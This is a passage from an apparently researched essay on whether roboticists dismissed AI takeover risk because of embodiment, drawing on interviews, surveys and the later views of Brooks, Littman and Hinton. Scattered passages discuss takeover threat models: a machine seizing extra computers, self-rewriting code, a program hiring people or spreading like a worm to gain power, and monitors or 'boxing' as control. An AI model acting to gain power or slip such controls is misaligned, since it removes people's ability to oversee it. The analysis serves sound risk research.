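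Hayes, a logician, stressed AI's physical limits more than the others did. When Kruel asked him to compare AI with nanotechnology, Hayes replied that nanotechnology could make far-reaching changes to the physical environment, but "AI poses no such threat." He pictured a superintelligent machine as an unworldly boffin who answers questions and wants to be left alone to think. He wrote that such a machine would have no ambition, and could not change much even if it did.

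Readers on the forum replied that such a machine would have reason to take over more computers. Bostrom later made a similar argument using the Riemann hypothesis as an example. The argument applies to Hayes's boffin only if the boffin chooses among ways to get a better answer. A program that plans its own research might well decide that it needs more hardware, but one that runs a fixed calculation and prints the result makes no such choice.

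Hayes also denied that machine learning could lead to an intelligence explosion. He argued that a learning program is the same program after it has learned something, just as people who learn become better informed without becoming more intelligent. His argument is plausible for a program that learns to recognise faces, but less convincing for one that learns to write better learning programs, because its successor could be a different program.

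Legg was far more worried. He had co-founded the AI company DeepMind the year before, according to NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, and he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. His "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" was the chance of extinction within about a year of something like human-level AI, though he added that nobody had a good estimate. He thought the people who had built a human-level AI, rather than the AI itself, would probably scale it up to something significantly better, after which it might start improving itself. That self-improvement could be very fast, or impossible if extra computing power brought rapidly diminishing returns.

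He wanted work on AI risk to get much more funding, though he doubted that money alone would help. He also worried about what would happen if everyone took his advice at once. He thought that by the time mainstream researchers became concerned, companies or governments might be panicking in secret and starting an arms race.

Schmidhuber's replies, which XiXiDu (2011), in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, published that June, are harder to classify. He put a high probability on rapid self-improvement within the next few decades, mostly because some of his own group's work seemed "almost there". He meant the Gödel machine, a design he had published in 2003. It works roughly as follows:

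- The machine starts with a program for choosing actions, a formal statement of what counts as reward, and a second program that searches for mathematical proofs.
- The proof searcher looks for a change to the machine's code that would provably increase its expected reward, counting the time the machine has left.
- When it finds such a proof, the machine makes the change. The change can affect any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

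Schmidhuber considered the design optimal in theory, but it starts with a method that can be extremely slow. He acknowledged that this slowness mattered for many real-world problems because they are so small. Proving that a shortcut works can take far longer than the time the shortcut would save. "Almost there" was therefore a generous description, because nobody could yet run the machine on anything practical.

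Schmidhuber thought attempts to ensure that all AIs would be friendly "seem doomed". He expected that once somebody published a practical recipe for AI, many users would give it their own goals, some of which would conflict with human goals. The laws of physics and the supply of resources would then determine which machines multiplied, and the survivors would define which values had been good. Moravec had made a similar prediction about wild robots in the asteroids, but Schmidhuber's argument did not depend on robots.

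People on LessWrong argued about whether Kruel had asked good questions. In one version of LessWrong's page *Interview series on risks from AI*, they called the series "unreflective, poorly thought-out", and in another they accused Kruel of taking no care to avoid questions that experts would disdain. He improved the questions in the later set, replacing "human-level" with being roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. A machine could meet most of that definition without being able to pick up a cup, so people who thought that building capable hands was the hard part had less reason to give a late date.

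### Littman and the roboticists' maxim

When Kruel asked whether a human-level AI might improve itself to vastly superhuman intelligence within hours or days, Littman put the chance at essentially zero and gave fuller reasons than most. He didn't think a machine could boost its intelligence by introspection, because intelligence involves "experimenting with the world and seeing what works and what doesn't". He then borrowed the maxim Brooks had used to defend his robots, that the world is its own best model. He wrote that anything less than the real world is excellent for proposing solutions but not good enough for evaluating them.

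To see how much this could slow a machine down, suppose a program needs 10,000 attempts to learn to pick up a mug. If each attempt takes a robot arm 30 seconds, learning takes about three and a half days, assuming the arm never breaks. In a simulation that runs a thousand attempts a second, it takes ten seconds. But if the simulation gets the friction of wet china slightly wrong, the program may learn a grip that drops real mugs, and the error won't show up until the grip is tried on one.

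Like Kelly's complaint about "thinkism", the maxim matters much less when a program is working on software. A new chess program can play the old one a thousand times overnight. Littman worked in reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error, and many of those trials take place inside a computer. He did allow for some experiments, and raised his estimate to 1% when Kruel gave the machine five years and a fast internet connection.

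Littman's dates were partly a joke. Readers noticed that he gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance only twelve years later. He explained that he had been "mostly being cheeky" and had taken 2050 from a graph about 3-SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. With *n* variables there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations to check, but researchers had gradually found methods that take *c*<sup>*n*</sup> steps, with smaller and smaller values of *c*. Littman had plotted these values about fifteen years earlier and found that a straight line through them fell below 1 in 2050.

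The line can't do that, because below 1 a longer puzzle would take less time to solve than a shorter one. Littman knew such extrapolation was unreliable and said he didn't put much stake in it, although the resulting number looks as serious as the others when it is listed in a table. He had also surveyed his colleagues at Princeton in 2001, and thought such surveys revealed more about researchers' state of mind than about the future.

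Apart from what they taught him about the limits of machines, robots affected Littman's view by making audiences think of *The Terminator*. His group sometimes used them for demonstrations because people without technical training found a learning robot easier to follow than pages of equations. After every demonstration, somebody asked whether this was the first step towards Skynet. Littman compared the question to "have you stopped beating your wife" and complained that it ended all useful discussion. A researcher who has heard it many times may well hear it again in a philosopher's careful argument.

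Littman thought the public was already oversensitive to AI risk and lacked the technical understanding to judge it for themselves. When Kruel asked whether researchers should first work out how to make AI provably friendly, Littman said no, because he didn't think it was possible. He wrote that humans aren't provably friendly either, even after thousands of years of practice at negotiating with them. But if a machine were dangerous, being unable to prove it safe would be a reason for more concern. His answer makes sense only alongside his belief that the danger was tiny, which he supported with little more than the remark that human stupidity would be to blame if society collapsed.

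### The survey of 2012–13

Kruel's interviewees could explain their views, but there were too few of them to show how common any view was. Müller and Bostrom instead sent multiple-choice questions, which left less room for explanation, to about 550 people. They asked about machines that could do most human jobs and avoided the phrase "human-level" because it annoyed some researchers.

| Group | Replies | Even odds by (median) | 90% likely by (median) | Chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome (mean) |
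|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of AI conference | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 2080 | 35% |
| General AI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 2065 | 36% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 2093 | 19% |
| Hundred most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 2070 | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 2075 | 31% |

Respondents from the philosophy conference and the most-cited authors gave almost the same date for a 50% chance of human-level machines, but the philosophy group thought a bad outcome much more likely. A distant date therefore can't be the whole reason the most-cited authors were less worried. They also thought machines were less likely to greatly surpass people within thirty years of reaching human level. Their median estimate was 50%, compared with 90% among respondents from the general AI conferences.

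Müller and Bostrom described the groups' disagreement about danger as one between theoretical and technical groups. That doesn't fit well, since by their own account the vast majority of the general AI participants did technical work. It may matter more that the two more pessimistic groups had attended meetings that Müller or Bostrom's institute had organised or hosted, one of them about the impacts and risks of general AI. People who travel to Oxford for a meeting like that are probably more worried than colleagues who don't.

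The gloomier groups also supplied two-thirds of the answers. If all four groups counted equally, the average chance of a bad outcome would fall from 31% to about 28%. Averages can also mislead in small groups. The most-cited authors' average of 8% could come from 29 people who all said 8%, or from two who felt certain of catastrophe and 27 who put it at 1%. The median dates leave out the 28 people who said that the machine would never be 90% likely.

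No group in the survey consisted of roboticists, but one question included options about bodies and robotics. Before giving any dates, respondents ticked the research approaches that might contribute most to such a machine. About 35% (59 people) ticked "embodied systems" and only 4% (about seven people) ticked "robotics", compared with 48% for cognitive science and 40% for neural networks. Many respondents evidently thought that a body mattered but didn't expect robotics to supply the key ideas.

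In one of the few direct checks of the embodiment explanation from before 2015, Müller and Bostrom looked at whether respondents who thought embodied systems were crucial expected high-level machine intelligence to take longer. They found no relevant correlation. With only 170 replies, they could have missed a small effect, and the check covered expected dates but not expected danger. Someone who chose "embodied systems" might have expected such a machine by 2040 and also thought it would be harmless. The result is also harder to interpret because the survey defined such a machine by its ability to do human professions, many of which, such as nursing and plumbing, need a body.

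### LeCun, Jordan, Bengio and Hinton in 2014

By 2014 journalists wanted to hear from the people who had made neural networks work. Yann LeCun directed AI research at Facebook, Yoshua Bengio ran a laboratory at the University of Montreal, and Geoffrey Hinton worked for Google and the University of Toronto. Michael Jordan, an equally eminent machine learning researcher at Berkeley, was much less excited about deep learning.

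Hinton left the least evidence of his views on takeover. He answered questions on Reddit in November 2014, but KDnuggets' *Geoff Hinton AMA* (2014) describes a session about the details of neural networks, their biological inspiration and his philosophy of research. Inferring an opinion on takeover from that session would be a mistake, as it would be with Veloso's interview about her career.

The other three mostly said that dangerous machines were a long way off. In his own Reddit session, on 15 May 2014, LeCun replied to a question about Yudkowsky's work that researchers were "very, very far from building machines intelligent enough to present an existential risk". He wrote that this left time to think about the problem, but that people had to take it very seriously, as they had with biotechnology and nuclear technology. He expected AI to arrive gradually and to be about as disruptive as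 indoor plumbing, vaccines or the car. He signed the 2015 open letter, which is consistent with these views.

LeCun and Bengio both appeared in Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015). Its writer chose researchers for their experience with machine learning, without looking at their published opinions, and found that time was the common theme in their answers. One interviewee said researchers would be baffled if they could soon build a machine with the intelligence of a mouse. The headline greatly overstated the researchers' confidence. By the writer's own account, Bengio talked about the present without ruling out a future danger.

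The writer also asked Vicarious, a start-up Musk had invested in to keep an eye on AI, what it was doing to guard against superintelligence, and the company said it was doing nothing. That fits its founders' view that nobody would create superintelligence suddenly or by accident, but it also means that the company's lack of precautions was not evidence that precautions were unnecessary.

In an October 2014 interview, *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data* (Gomes, 2014), Jordan concentrated on how little existing systems could do. He agreed that programs could recognise faces and identify a cup or a dog in a picture, but said they couldn't cope with a cluttered scene or answer questions such as "What if I sit down on that?" Search engines had trouble with the word "not", as in a request for a city that is not near a river. He compared claiming that computers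 had solved vision to claiming to understand all of physics because an apple had fallen from a tree.

LeCun had a similar test for people who said they had solved general AI. According to FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*, he advised asking them for their error rate on MNIST or ImageNet, standard collections of handwritten digits and photographs, respectively. This is a good way to expose a start-up's exaggerated claims, but like Jordan's examples it is about the machines of 2014, so Bostrom could have agreed with it.

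When Gomes asked about the singularity, Jordan said he luckily never ran into people who believed in it. He said he would enjoy the subject as he enjoyed science fiction, but the people who discussed it didn't produce any algorithms he could use. His complaint was about usefulness and leaves open whether they were right. The interview needs to be read with some care, because *Thoughts on big data from Michael Jordan* (Domagoj, 2014) relays Jordan's protest that he did not consider big data a delusion.

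Jordan did fear harm from machine learning. He said that if people built thousands of bridges without any science, many would fall down, and that people who trusted predictions without knowing the likely size of the errors would occasionally make disastrous decisions. He thought it would take decades to develop methods with real guarantees. The safety writers also wanted guarantees, but they were worried about future machines that would be far too capable, whereas Jordan was worried about people relying on inadequate ones.

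LeCun also argued that intelligence and autonomy are different things. Popular Science's writer considered this the central issue, and added that AI systems do not compete and reproduce like animals. Hayes had made a similar point with his example of the boffin. Russell answered that a machine can do harm simply by pursuing a badly specified objective. His answer works against both of them if somebody gives the machine an objective and lets it act.

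LeCun found it reassuring that intelligence didn't bring autonomy with it, but his field was already trying to add autonomy. In the same Reddit session, according to FastML, he named control and planning, for robots or for systems that hold conversations, among the next frontiers for deep learning. A system that plans chooses actions to reach a goal. He also expected maintenance robots, whose absence made the physical infrastructure objection so strong, to be one of the biggest applications of machine learning in the coming decade.

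Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher who had sat on the AAAI panel, took a position somewhere between the panel's and the safety writers'. In *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion* (2015), he rejected the picture of researchers piling up a substance called "Smartonium" until it explodes like a nuclear bomb. But in the essay's full title he also promised a way to prevent an intelligence explosion, which suggests he thought one was possible.

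Selman attributed the change in opinion since 2009 mainly to better machine perception. For fifty years, he recalled, researchers had written reasoning and planning programs assuming that something else would identify what was in front of the program, but nothing could. Even Thrun's car Stanley, which won the 2005 desert race, "drove around 'blind'", he said. In his view, once neural networks could supply the missing information, all those older programs became useful and systems were finally becoming "grounded in the world".

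Brooks had treated grounding as a reason to expect a long wait, but Selman, the AAAI panel's co-chair, announced that it had begun. This progress had come mostly from faster computers and far more data, which Selman saw as support for Moravec's view that weak hardware had been holding AI back. He admitted that many machine learning researchers had abandoned neural networks and hadn't seen the advance coming. He still thought common sense was a serious gap. A person who reads that a large ball crashed through a table because it was made of Styrofoam knows that the table was Styrofoam, but it wasn't clear when a program would be able to infer this.

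He reported that researchers didn't agree on what to do as AI approached human level. He suggested provable limits on what a system could do, or a separate AI to monitor it. He thought researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones. Restricting the technology inside the drones would be much harder, because driverless cars needed it too.

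## Whether embodiment explains the dismissal

Since many machine learning researchers dismissed takeover too, roboticists may have had the same reasons as everyone else. If embodiment explains the roboticists' dismissal, the record should look like this:

- When roboticists explain why they aren't worried, they mention bodies, power and repairs more often than machine learning researchers do.
- They made these arguments in technical work before journalists asked them about takeover.
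- Their opinions change when robots get better at handling things, and much less when programs get better at language.

### Fifteen people and their reasons

Müller and Bostrom let people add comments to their 2012–13 survey, and PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments* includes signed remarks by several roboticists. Wolfram Burgard, who worked on mobile robots at the University of Freiburg, had "no fears in this regard" and looked forward to smarter machines in transport, factories and homes. Tijn van der Zant, who founded the household robot competition RoboCup@Home, was worried. He thought machines descended from household robots would want to help people, but those descended from military projects might not. He asked what research would make it more likely that the technology would "help us and not wipe us out".

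Dietterich, the machine learning researcher, wrote in the same survey that he saw little incentive to build machines with broad powers to act. He thought the chief danger was that machines might manipulate people into acting for them, but he doubted this would happen because it would take several machines with different owners working together.

Other statements come from the press. Sherman (2015), in *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots*, quoted Horvitz, who did not think people would lose control of AI because they would be "very proactive" about how they used it. Sherman also quoted Jeff Hawkins, a co-founder of Numenta, which bases its software on theories of the brain. Hawkins wrote that this technology would not lead to "self-replicating robots with uncontrollable intentions". Jorge Heraud, who built farm robots, told Business Insider in 2014 that there was nothing to worry about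 "for a long while" (*Scientists Are Afraid To Talk About The Robot Apocalypse*).

The table lists these people alongside some whose views are already familiar. "Infrastructure" covers any argument about machines needing materials, factories or the ability to copy themselves.

| Person | Field | Date | Conclusion | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hans Moravec | Robotics | 1988–98 | Machines will replace people | Cheap computing; robots that build copies of themselves |
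| Tijn van der Zant | Robotics | 2012–13 | Machines might wipe people out | Fast progress; military projects |
| Rodney Brooks | Robotics | 2014 | People should relax | Time scale, volition, body |
| Alan Winfield | Robotics | 2014 | Disaster very unlikely | Human control; too many steps required |
| Matthew Howard | Robotics | 2014 | Films are to blame for the fear | Body |
| Jorge Heraud | Robotics | 2014 | No worry for a long while | Time scale |
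| Wolfram Burgard | Robotics | 2012–13 | No fears | Expected benefits |
| Brandon Rohrer | Robotics | 2011–13 | Extinction under 1% likely | None |
| Yann LeCun | Machine learning | 2014–15 | No existential threat yet | Time scale, volition |
| Yoshua Bengio | Machine learning | 2015 | No present danger | Time scale |
| Michael Littman | Machine learning | January 2015 | Takeover is science fiction | Infrastructure; limits of computation |
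| Thomas Dietterich | Machine learning | 2012–13 | Doubtful | Human control |
| Jeff Hawkins | Machine learning | March 2015 | No existential threat | Infrastructure, volition |
| Eric Horvitz | Machine learning and AI | March 2015 | People won't lose control | Human control |
| Shane Legg | Machine learning | 2011 | Greatest risk of the century | Self-improvement might be very fast |

Twelve of the fifteen, six roboticists and six machine learning researchers, dismissed the danger or thought it could wait. Two from each group mentioned bodies or infrastructure, and two from each group mentioned time scale.

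These counts include borderline examples of the body and infrastructure arguments. Howard said that real robots were less capable than many insects, which could refer to their brains as much as their bodies. Hawkins only denied that his kind of software would lead to robots that copy themselves.

The fullest argument about infrastructure in the table came from machine learning. Littman (2015) published an essay on Live Science on 28 January, less than three weeks after the open letter. He wrote that faster computers take more than ingenuity, because building them "requires real-world resources". Each generation of chips also needs a more expensive factory than the last, and quantum physics limits how fast a transistor can switch. These are good reasons to doubt that a machine could multiply its hardware overnight, but weaker reasons to doubt that a program could improve its own code on existing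 computers.

Littman's other argument was about computation. He wrote that most of the problems people associate with human intelligence are NP-complete, a class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in general. (His example, factoring large numbers, was a bad one, since most specialists doubt that it belongs to the class.) He thought people manage by taking shortcuts, using a "cartoonish mental model" of the part of the world they care about. But a machine could take shortcuts too, and if they were better than people's, it could outwit people without finding perfect answers.

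Littman is also hard to classify, because in 2015 he was a faculty leader of a robotics initiative at Brown University. If he counts as a roboticist, three of seven roboticists mentioned bodies or infrastructure, compared with one of five machine learning researchers, and the hypothesis looks much better supported.

Even a random sample of this size could miss a real difference between the fields. Suppose 60% of unworried roboticists and 20% of unworried machine learning researchers cited bodies or infrastructure. In random samples of six from each field, the roboticists' share would fail to come out higher about one time in nine. If the true shares were 40% and 20%, this would happen about one time in three. The people in the table are not a random sample, because it includes only those who were asked, who answered, and whose answers survived.

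This sample was hand-picked, but it can still refute universal claims. Burgard, a leading roboticist, was unworried and said nothing about bodies, so not every unworried roboticist cited embodiment. Littman made the physical argument although he was known mainly for machine learning. Moravec cared a great deal about bodies and still expected machines to win.

### What they wrote before anyone asked

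Brooks's technical papers on embodiment came long before reporters asked him about malevolent AI, as we would expect if embodiment explained his dismissal of the risk. But those papers were about how to build intelligent machines, and he didn't cite embodiment as a reason not to worry about malevolent AI until 2014.

Similarly, Carlson and Murphy had published the best evidence for the infrastructure objection by 2005, but Singer, who wasn't a roboticist, stated the objection most clearly.

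The survey comments offer another check, because respondents could write whatever they liked. Rolf Pfeifer of the University of Zurich, one of the best-known advocates of embodiment after Brooks, asked what "most human professions" meant, pointed out that the professions would have changed completely by then, and said he could offer little more than guesses. He did not write that a machine would need a body to do most human jobs.

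Benjamin Kuipers, the roboticist whose own work sometimes scared him, drew a reason for caution from mathematics. David Hilbert's plan to mechanise mathematics looked plausible in 1900 but not by 1935, because Kurt Gödel had found a barrier nobody expected. Kuipers didn't think Gödel's theorem itself stood in the way of AI, but he thought something equally unexpected might.

Fabio Bonsignorio, another roboticist, did connect the body with machine intelligence, but his argument was hardly reassuring. He thought existing methods had hit a bottleneck because robots became exponentially more complicated as their tasks got harder. He expected engineers to get past it by copying how animals think and move, which would "incidentally" produce high-level machine intelligence.

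Some of the clearest remarks about bodies came from people outside robotics. Caspar Bowden, a privacy campaigner, asked whether the survey's definition required android robots. He wrote that a program might do the job of an ordinary accountant or lawyer, but not that of a tennis player. Argyris Dentsoras, who used AI in engineering design, thought the definition should include physical work.

The best-known roboticists who left comments on the survey could have said that bodies were the obstacle, but they didn't. Their silence on this point doesn't prove much, and Pfeifer may have been irritated by the questions.

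### Did roboticists expect a longer wait?

Embodiment could also have influenced roboticists' views indirectly. They might have said "it's centuries away" because robot hands were so hard to build, even if they didn't mention hands. If so, they should have expected a longer wait than other AI researchers did.

In early 2017 the AI researcher Toby Walsh tested this directly by surveying the two fields separately, though he was mainly interested in jobs (Walsh 2017, *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*). His robotics group had 101 people, drawn from authors at the robotics conference ICRA and fellows of the IEEE's robotics society. His AI group had 200 authors from two general AI conferences. For comparison, he also surveyed readers of The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public.

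He asked all three groups Müller and Bostrom's question about when machines would be able to do most human professions. The median answers were:

| Chance | Robotics experts | AI experts | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2033 | 2035 | 2026 |
| 50% | 2065 | 2061 | 2039 |
| 90% | 2118 | 2109 | 2060 |

The roboticists' date for a 50% chance was four years later than the AI experts', a small gap compared with the 22 years or more between each group and the public. For a 10% chance, the roboticists' date was two years earlier. The definition should have widened any difference between roboticists and AI experts, because many professions involve physical work and roboticists know best how badly machines do it.

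Small differences in these dates mean very little. Respondents chose from a list that jumped from 2050 to 2075, and Walsh estimated the medians by interpolating between the options, so 2061 and 2065 both fall between the same two options. The last dated option was 2100, so 2109 and 2118 must depend on an assumption about what people meant by "after 2100".

Walsh also showed everyone a list of 70 occupations and asked which were at risk of automation in the next two decades. Roboticists picked 29.0 on average and AI experts 31.1. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.096). The true gap could be anywhere from nothing to nearly five occupations, by a rough calculation from Walsh's figures. So roboticists may have thought slightly fewer jobs were at risk, but there is no sign that struggling with hardware gave them a drastically different view of the future.

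This is the best evidence against the indirect version of the hypothesis, but it has limits. Walsh surveyed people two years after the period this report covers, and his AI group included specialists in logic and planning as well as machine learning. He kept sending out questionnaires until at least 100 roboticists had replied, and those who did may have been unusual. He also didn't ask about danger, so a roboticist and a machine learning researcher could agree on 2065 and still disagree completely about the risk.

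Other surveys are less useful here. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) had 352 respondents, all drawn from two machine learning conferences. They estimated when AI would be able to fold laundry as well as translate languages, but the survey had no group of roboticists to compare them with. More recent surveys that treat robotics as a separate field and ask about takeover are hard to find.

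Walsh also described a poll from March 2016, in which Oren Etzioni asked fellows of the AAAI when they expected superintelligence. Of the 80 who replied, none said within ten years, six said in 10 to 25 years, 54 said in more than 25 years, and 20 said never. Both Brooks and Hinton took part. The options were so broad that someone who expected superintelligence in 2045 and someone who expected it in 2316 would have chosen the same answer.

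Expecting AI to be far off therefore explains the dismissals better than embodiment does, because that expectation was common in both fields. But it isn't a full explanation, since the groups Müller and Bostrom surveyed differed a lot in how much danger they expected even when they gave nearly the same dates.

### Film questions, reputations and nearer dangers

Some researchers were tired of the subject. The roboticist Sabine Hauert wrote in *Nature* in May 2015 that she and her colleagues "spend dinner parties explaining that we are not evil", a line quoted in the World Economic Forum's *Should we be concerned about the safety of AI and robotics?* (2015). People told her they were worried about their jobs and about AI as an existential threat, after hearing a discussion she considered mostly one-sided. She responded by talking more. The comment's title, as listed in the University of Bristol's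 record of *Robotics* (2015), is a call to colleagues to shape the debate and not "shy from it", which suggests that some of them were avoiding it.

Machine learning researchers complained about fiction too. Stephen Muggleton, who worked on programs that learn logical rules, wrote in the Müller–Bostrom survey that fear of AI was "largely driven by sales of books and films". But roboticists probably faced more comparisons with fiction, because a robot looks more like something from a film than a spam filter does. People asked Littman about Skynet when he demonstrated his learning programs on robots. Working with robots could therefore make someone impatient with talk of takeover without convincing them of anything about intelligence and bodies, and an observer could easily mistake that impatience for an effect of embodiment.

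Fear for one's reputation is harder to measure, since people who have it tend not to say so. In 2014, a Business Insider reporter tried to interview academics and robotics professionals about a robot takeover, and four prominent people declined. A fifth, speaking on condition of anonymity, said that people in the field were afraid public discussion could hurt their credibility. This person also said they thought the topic had already been explained well enough, which sounds more like boredom than fear.

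The roboticists' reluctance is consistent with one expert's reply to Kruel, "I am a roboticist and not a futurist." That answer may have been an excuse, or it may have been an honest statement of the limits of the person's expertise. People in other parts of AI felt similar pressure. In Prospect's *Artificial intelligence*, a professor of AI explained that researchers stick to technical problems because they believe they can make progress there and "win respect in the eyes of their scientific peers".

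Researchers also disagreed about whether they should comment at all. AI Matters (2015) described a panel of six, including Russell and Veloso, at that year's IJCAI conference. Some panelists wanted AI organisations to issue press releases and speak on policy. Others thought nobody could speak for the whole community, or that scientists should present facts but not opinions. Someone who holds that last view will decline to answer a question about takeover whatever they believe.

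Concern about funding may also have contributed to the dismissal. Walsh warned in 2017 that AI funding had suffered "winters" when progress fell short of public expectations, and he wanted researchers to lower those expectations. A researcher who remembers losing a grant in one of these winters has a reason to play down superintelligence. After Musk's $10 million donation, however, funding was also available to people who took the danger seriously.

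Fear for reputation explains silence better than it explains dismissal. Brooks and Winfield both published their views under their own names in prominent places. But silence may have distorted the record of what other roboticists thought. Suppose that 30% of roboticists were privately worried, that 10% of the worried ones would say so to a reporter, and that half of the unworried ones would tell the reporter there was nothing to fear. Then only about 8% of the roboticists quoted in the press would sound worried. The bias could also run the other way if unworried people found the question too silly to answer. Nobody knows which effect was larger, so it is unclear how much dismissal needs explaining.

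The roboticists who did talk to Business Insider mostly raised other problems. Andra Keay, who ran an industry group called Silicon Valley Robotics, didn't believe in "a head-on conflict between humans and machines", but she was concerned that economic and ethical changes might make the world worse if people didn't pay attention. Frank Tobe, publisher of The Robot Report, was more worried. He wanted people to decide soon whether future robots would be "Superman or valet", and he feared that defence departments would choose Superman.

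Machine learning researchers had their own lists of nearer dangers. In March 2015, Dietterich considered mistakes, breakdowns and cyber attacks the most realistic risks, according to *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy* (Stauth, 2015). Littman's essay mentioned trading programs that crash the economy, power grids that overreact to fluctuations, and biases that keep under-represented minorities out of the field. Earlier, in Kruel's *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, he had ranked scientific risks, putting high-energy physics experiments first, biological agents second and AI "much lower".

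Researchers can prefer to work on present harms without thinking takeover is impossible. Dietterich welcomed Musk's donation and said it would support important work on safety. Among the rival explanations, a preference for working on present harms fits Winfield best, since he gave it himself. It applies equally well to robotics and machine learning.

### After large language models

The largest public changes of mind came from machine learning. In March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. Two months later, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement calling "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority. Bengio signed both. Hinton, who had just left Google to speak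 freely about the dangers, signed the second. He said he had once thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with them for the same line of research, signed neither.

Hinton had long been confident that neural networks would do remarkable things. In 2016 he predicted that software would make radiologists obsolete within five years, which turned out to be much too soon. In 2023 he revised his estimate of how close machines were to human intelligence in general because of their progress in language.

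Brooks saw the same progress and didn't change his mind. Fernholz profiled him for The New York Times in December 2025, in *He's the Godfather of Modern Robotics*. According to the copy in Deccan Herald, Brooks was planning a book about why people won't create intelligence artificially for another 300 years. He was also "very convinced" that humanoid robots would not match human hands, partly because nobody has a good way to record what fingers feel.

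Brooks's later forecasts are what the hypothesis predicts. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) accepted that language models were the next big thing in AI and credited coding assistants with real progress. Machines had plainly achieved one of the four childlike abilities he had listed in 2008, the language of a four-year-old. But he still expected robots' dexterity to be "pathetic" beyond 2036. That August, he was writing on his blog about how long technologies take to spread. He had already given up, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, on seeing robots deliver parcels to the door or care for elderly people before 2028.

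Physical limits also shape how he thinks about trends. In Newsweek's *The Myth Buster*, he said that engineers might double the efficiency of robots that lift things, but not improve it much beyond that. The price of machines that move heavy objects therefore won't fall the way the price of computing did, which was the trend Moravec had relied on.

However, Brooks also has a reason for scepticism that has nothing to do with bodies. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he argues that even software usually takes twenty years or more to spread widely, although copying it costs nothing. Development of the free operating system Linux began in 1991, but Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. He thinks a technology must be in large-scale use for more than fifty years before it reshapes the world economy. When a reader suggested that generative AI might shorten these cycles,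 he replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake.

If a laboratory demonstrated a perfect dexterous hand tomorrow, Brooks could still say that it would take decades to reach the world's kitchens. He is sceptical both because such a hand is hard to build and because deployment is slow, and we can't tell from his record since 2023 which reason matters more.

The argument about slow adoption is also a poor guide to takeover. Technologies spread slowly largely because customers are cautious, supply chains take time to build and businesses resist changing how they work. A program trying to gain power wouldn't have to wait for customers, just as the Storm worm infected at least a million computers without anyone buying it.

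His dates also fit the hypothesis poorly. He expected a wait of ten to a hundred years in 2008, centuries in 2014, and 300 years in 2025. Robot hands improved slowly over this period, so an estimate that followed progress in manipulation should have stayed about the same or become slightly shorter. He made these remarks on different occasions about slightly different things, so the trend may not mean much, but he doesn't seem to have been adjusting his forecast to the state of the hardware.

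Since 1991, Brooks has distinguished between situated and embodied machines, which helps show how little of the safety writers' argument depends on bodies. A machine is *situated* if the current state of the world directly affects what it does. It is *embodied* if it has a body whose actions directly affect what it senses. A program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers is neither. A robot thrown into the air that moves its limbs to stop itself spinning is embodied but not situated. A robot face that chats with people and reacts to their expressions is situated but hardly embodied. The warehouse carts his company makes are both.

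Brooks worries that companies are training humanoid robots in ways that leave them situated but not embodied, "just apps with legs and arms". That is a serious failing in a robot that has to lift an old woman out of the bath. But a program that reads its email, watches prices and hires people is already situated in roughly his sense, and Yudkowsky's scenario for gaining power starts with such a program. It would still need power stations to keep running, but it wouldn't need any physical experience of touch.

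In 2026 Brooks also wrote that the important work on language models was "boxing" them in, because companies can't release them as they come out of training. He was thinking mainly of invented legal citations and other mistakes stated confidently, not of takeover. Even so, he regards controlling a program without a body as a real engineering problem, which is quite different from his advice in 2014.

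Littman is the most useful comparison, because he works in machine learning and didn't change his mind. According to *Conversation with Michael Littman*, notes on a discussion in July 2017, he thought human-level AI was probably possible but many breakthroughs away. The notes also record that deep learning had disappointed him when he began working with it. Results often depended on a handful of settings being in exactly the right range. He concluded that nobody could yet do productive work on the risk. Asked to suppose that existing methods needed only more engineering, he guessed that loss of control still wouldn't be among the most urgent problems, but he wasn't sure because the premise was so far from his own view.

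By September 2025, language models were far more capable than the brittle systems of 2017, and Littman had become Brown's first associate provost for AI. According to Amii's *Why AI isn't as scary as you think with Michael Littman* (2025), he told a podcast, "We're the people, we're in charge here," and said that programs are just programs.

He gave a different main reason each time: the cost of building hardware in 2015, the missing breakthroughs in 2017 and human control in 2025. Interviewers asked him different questions, and a cheerful podcast isn't the place for a full argument. But his conclusion stayed the same while his reasons changed, so it may not depend on them. The same could be true of Brooks, and of people who were worried before 2015 and have since found new grounds for worry.

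Few roboticists are known to have changed their minds as publicly as Hinton and Bengio. This is consistent with the embodiment hypothesis, since AI's language ability improved much faster than robots' manual dexterity. But it could also just be because journalists interviewed the people who had invented the methods behind language models, few of whom were roboticists.

Not all roboticists share Brooks's view of robot hands. When he published his attack on humanoid robots in September 2025, the robotics researcher Chris Paxton wrote that he disagreed with it. Pras Velagapudi, chief technology officer of the humanoid robot company Agility Robotics, thought that general-purpose robots could be valuable without human-level dexterity. Neither was discussing takeover. But if robots' poor dexterity reassured roboticists about takeover, those who expect robots to become useful soon should be the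 most worried, and a survey could easily check whether they are.

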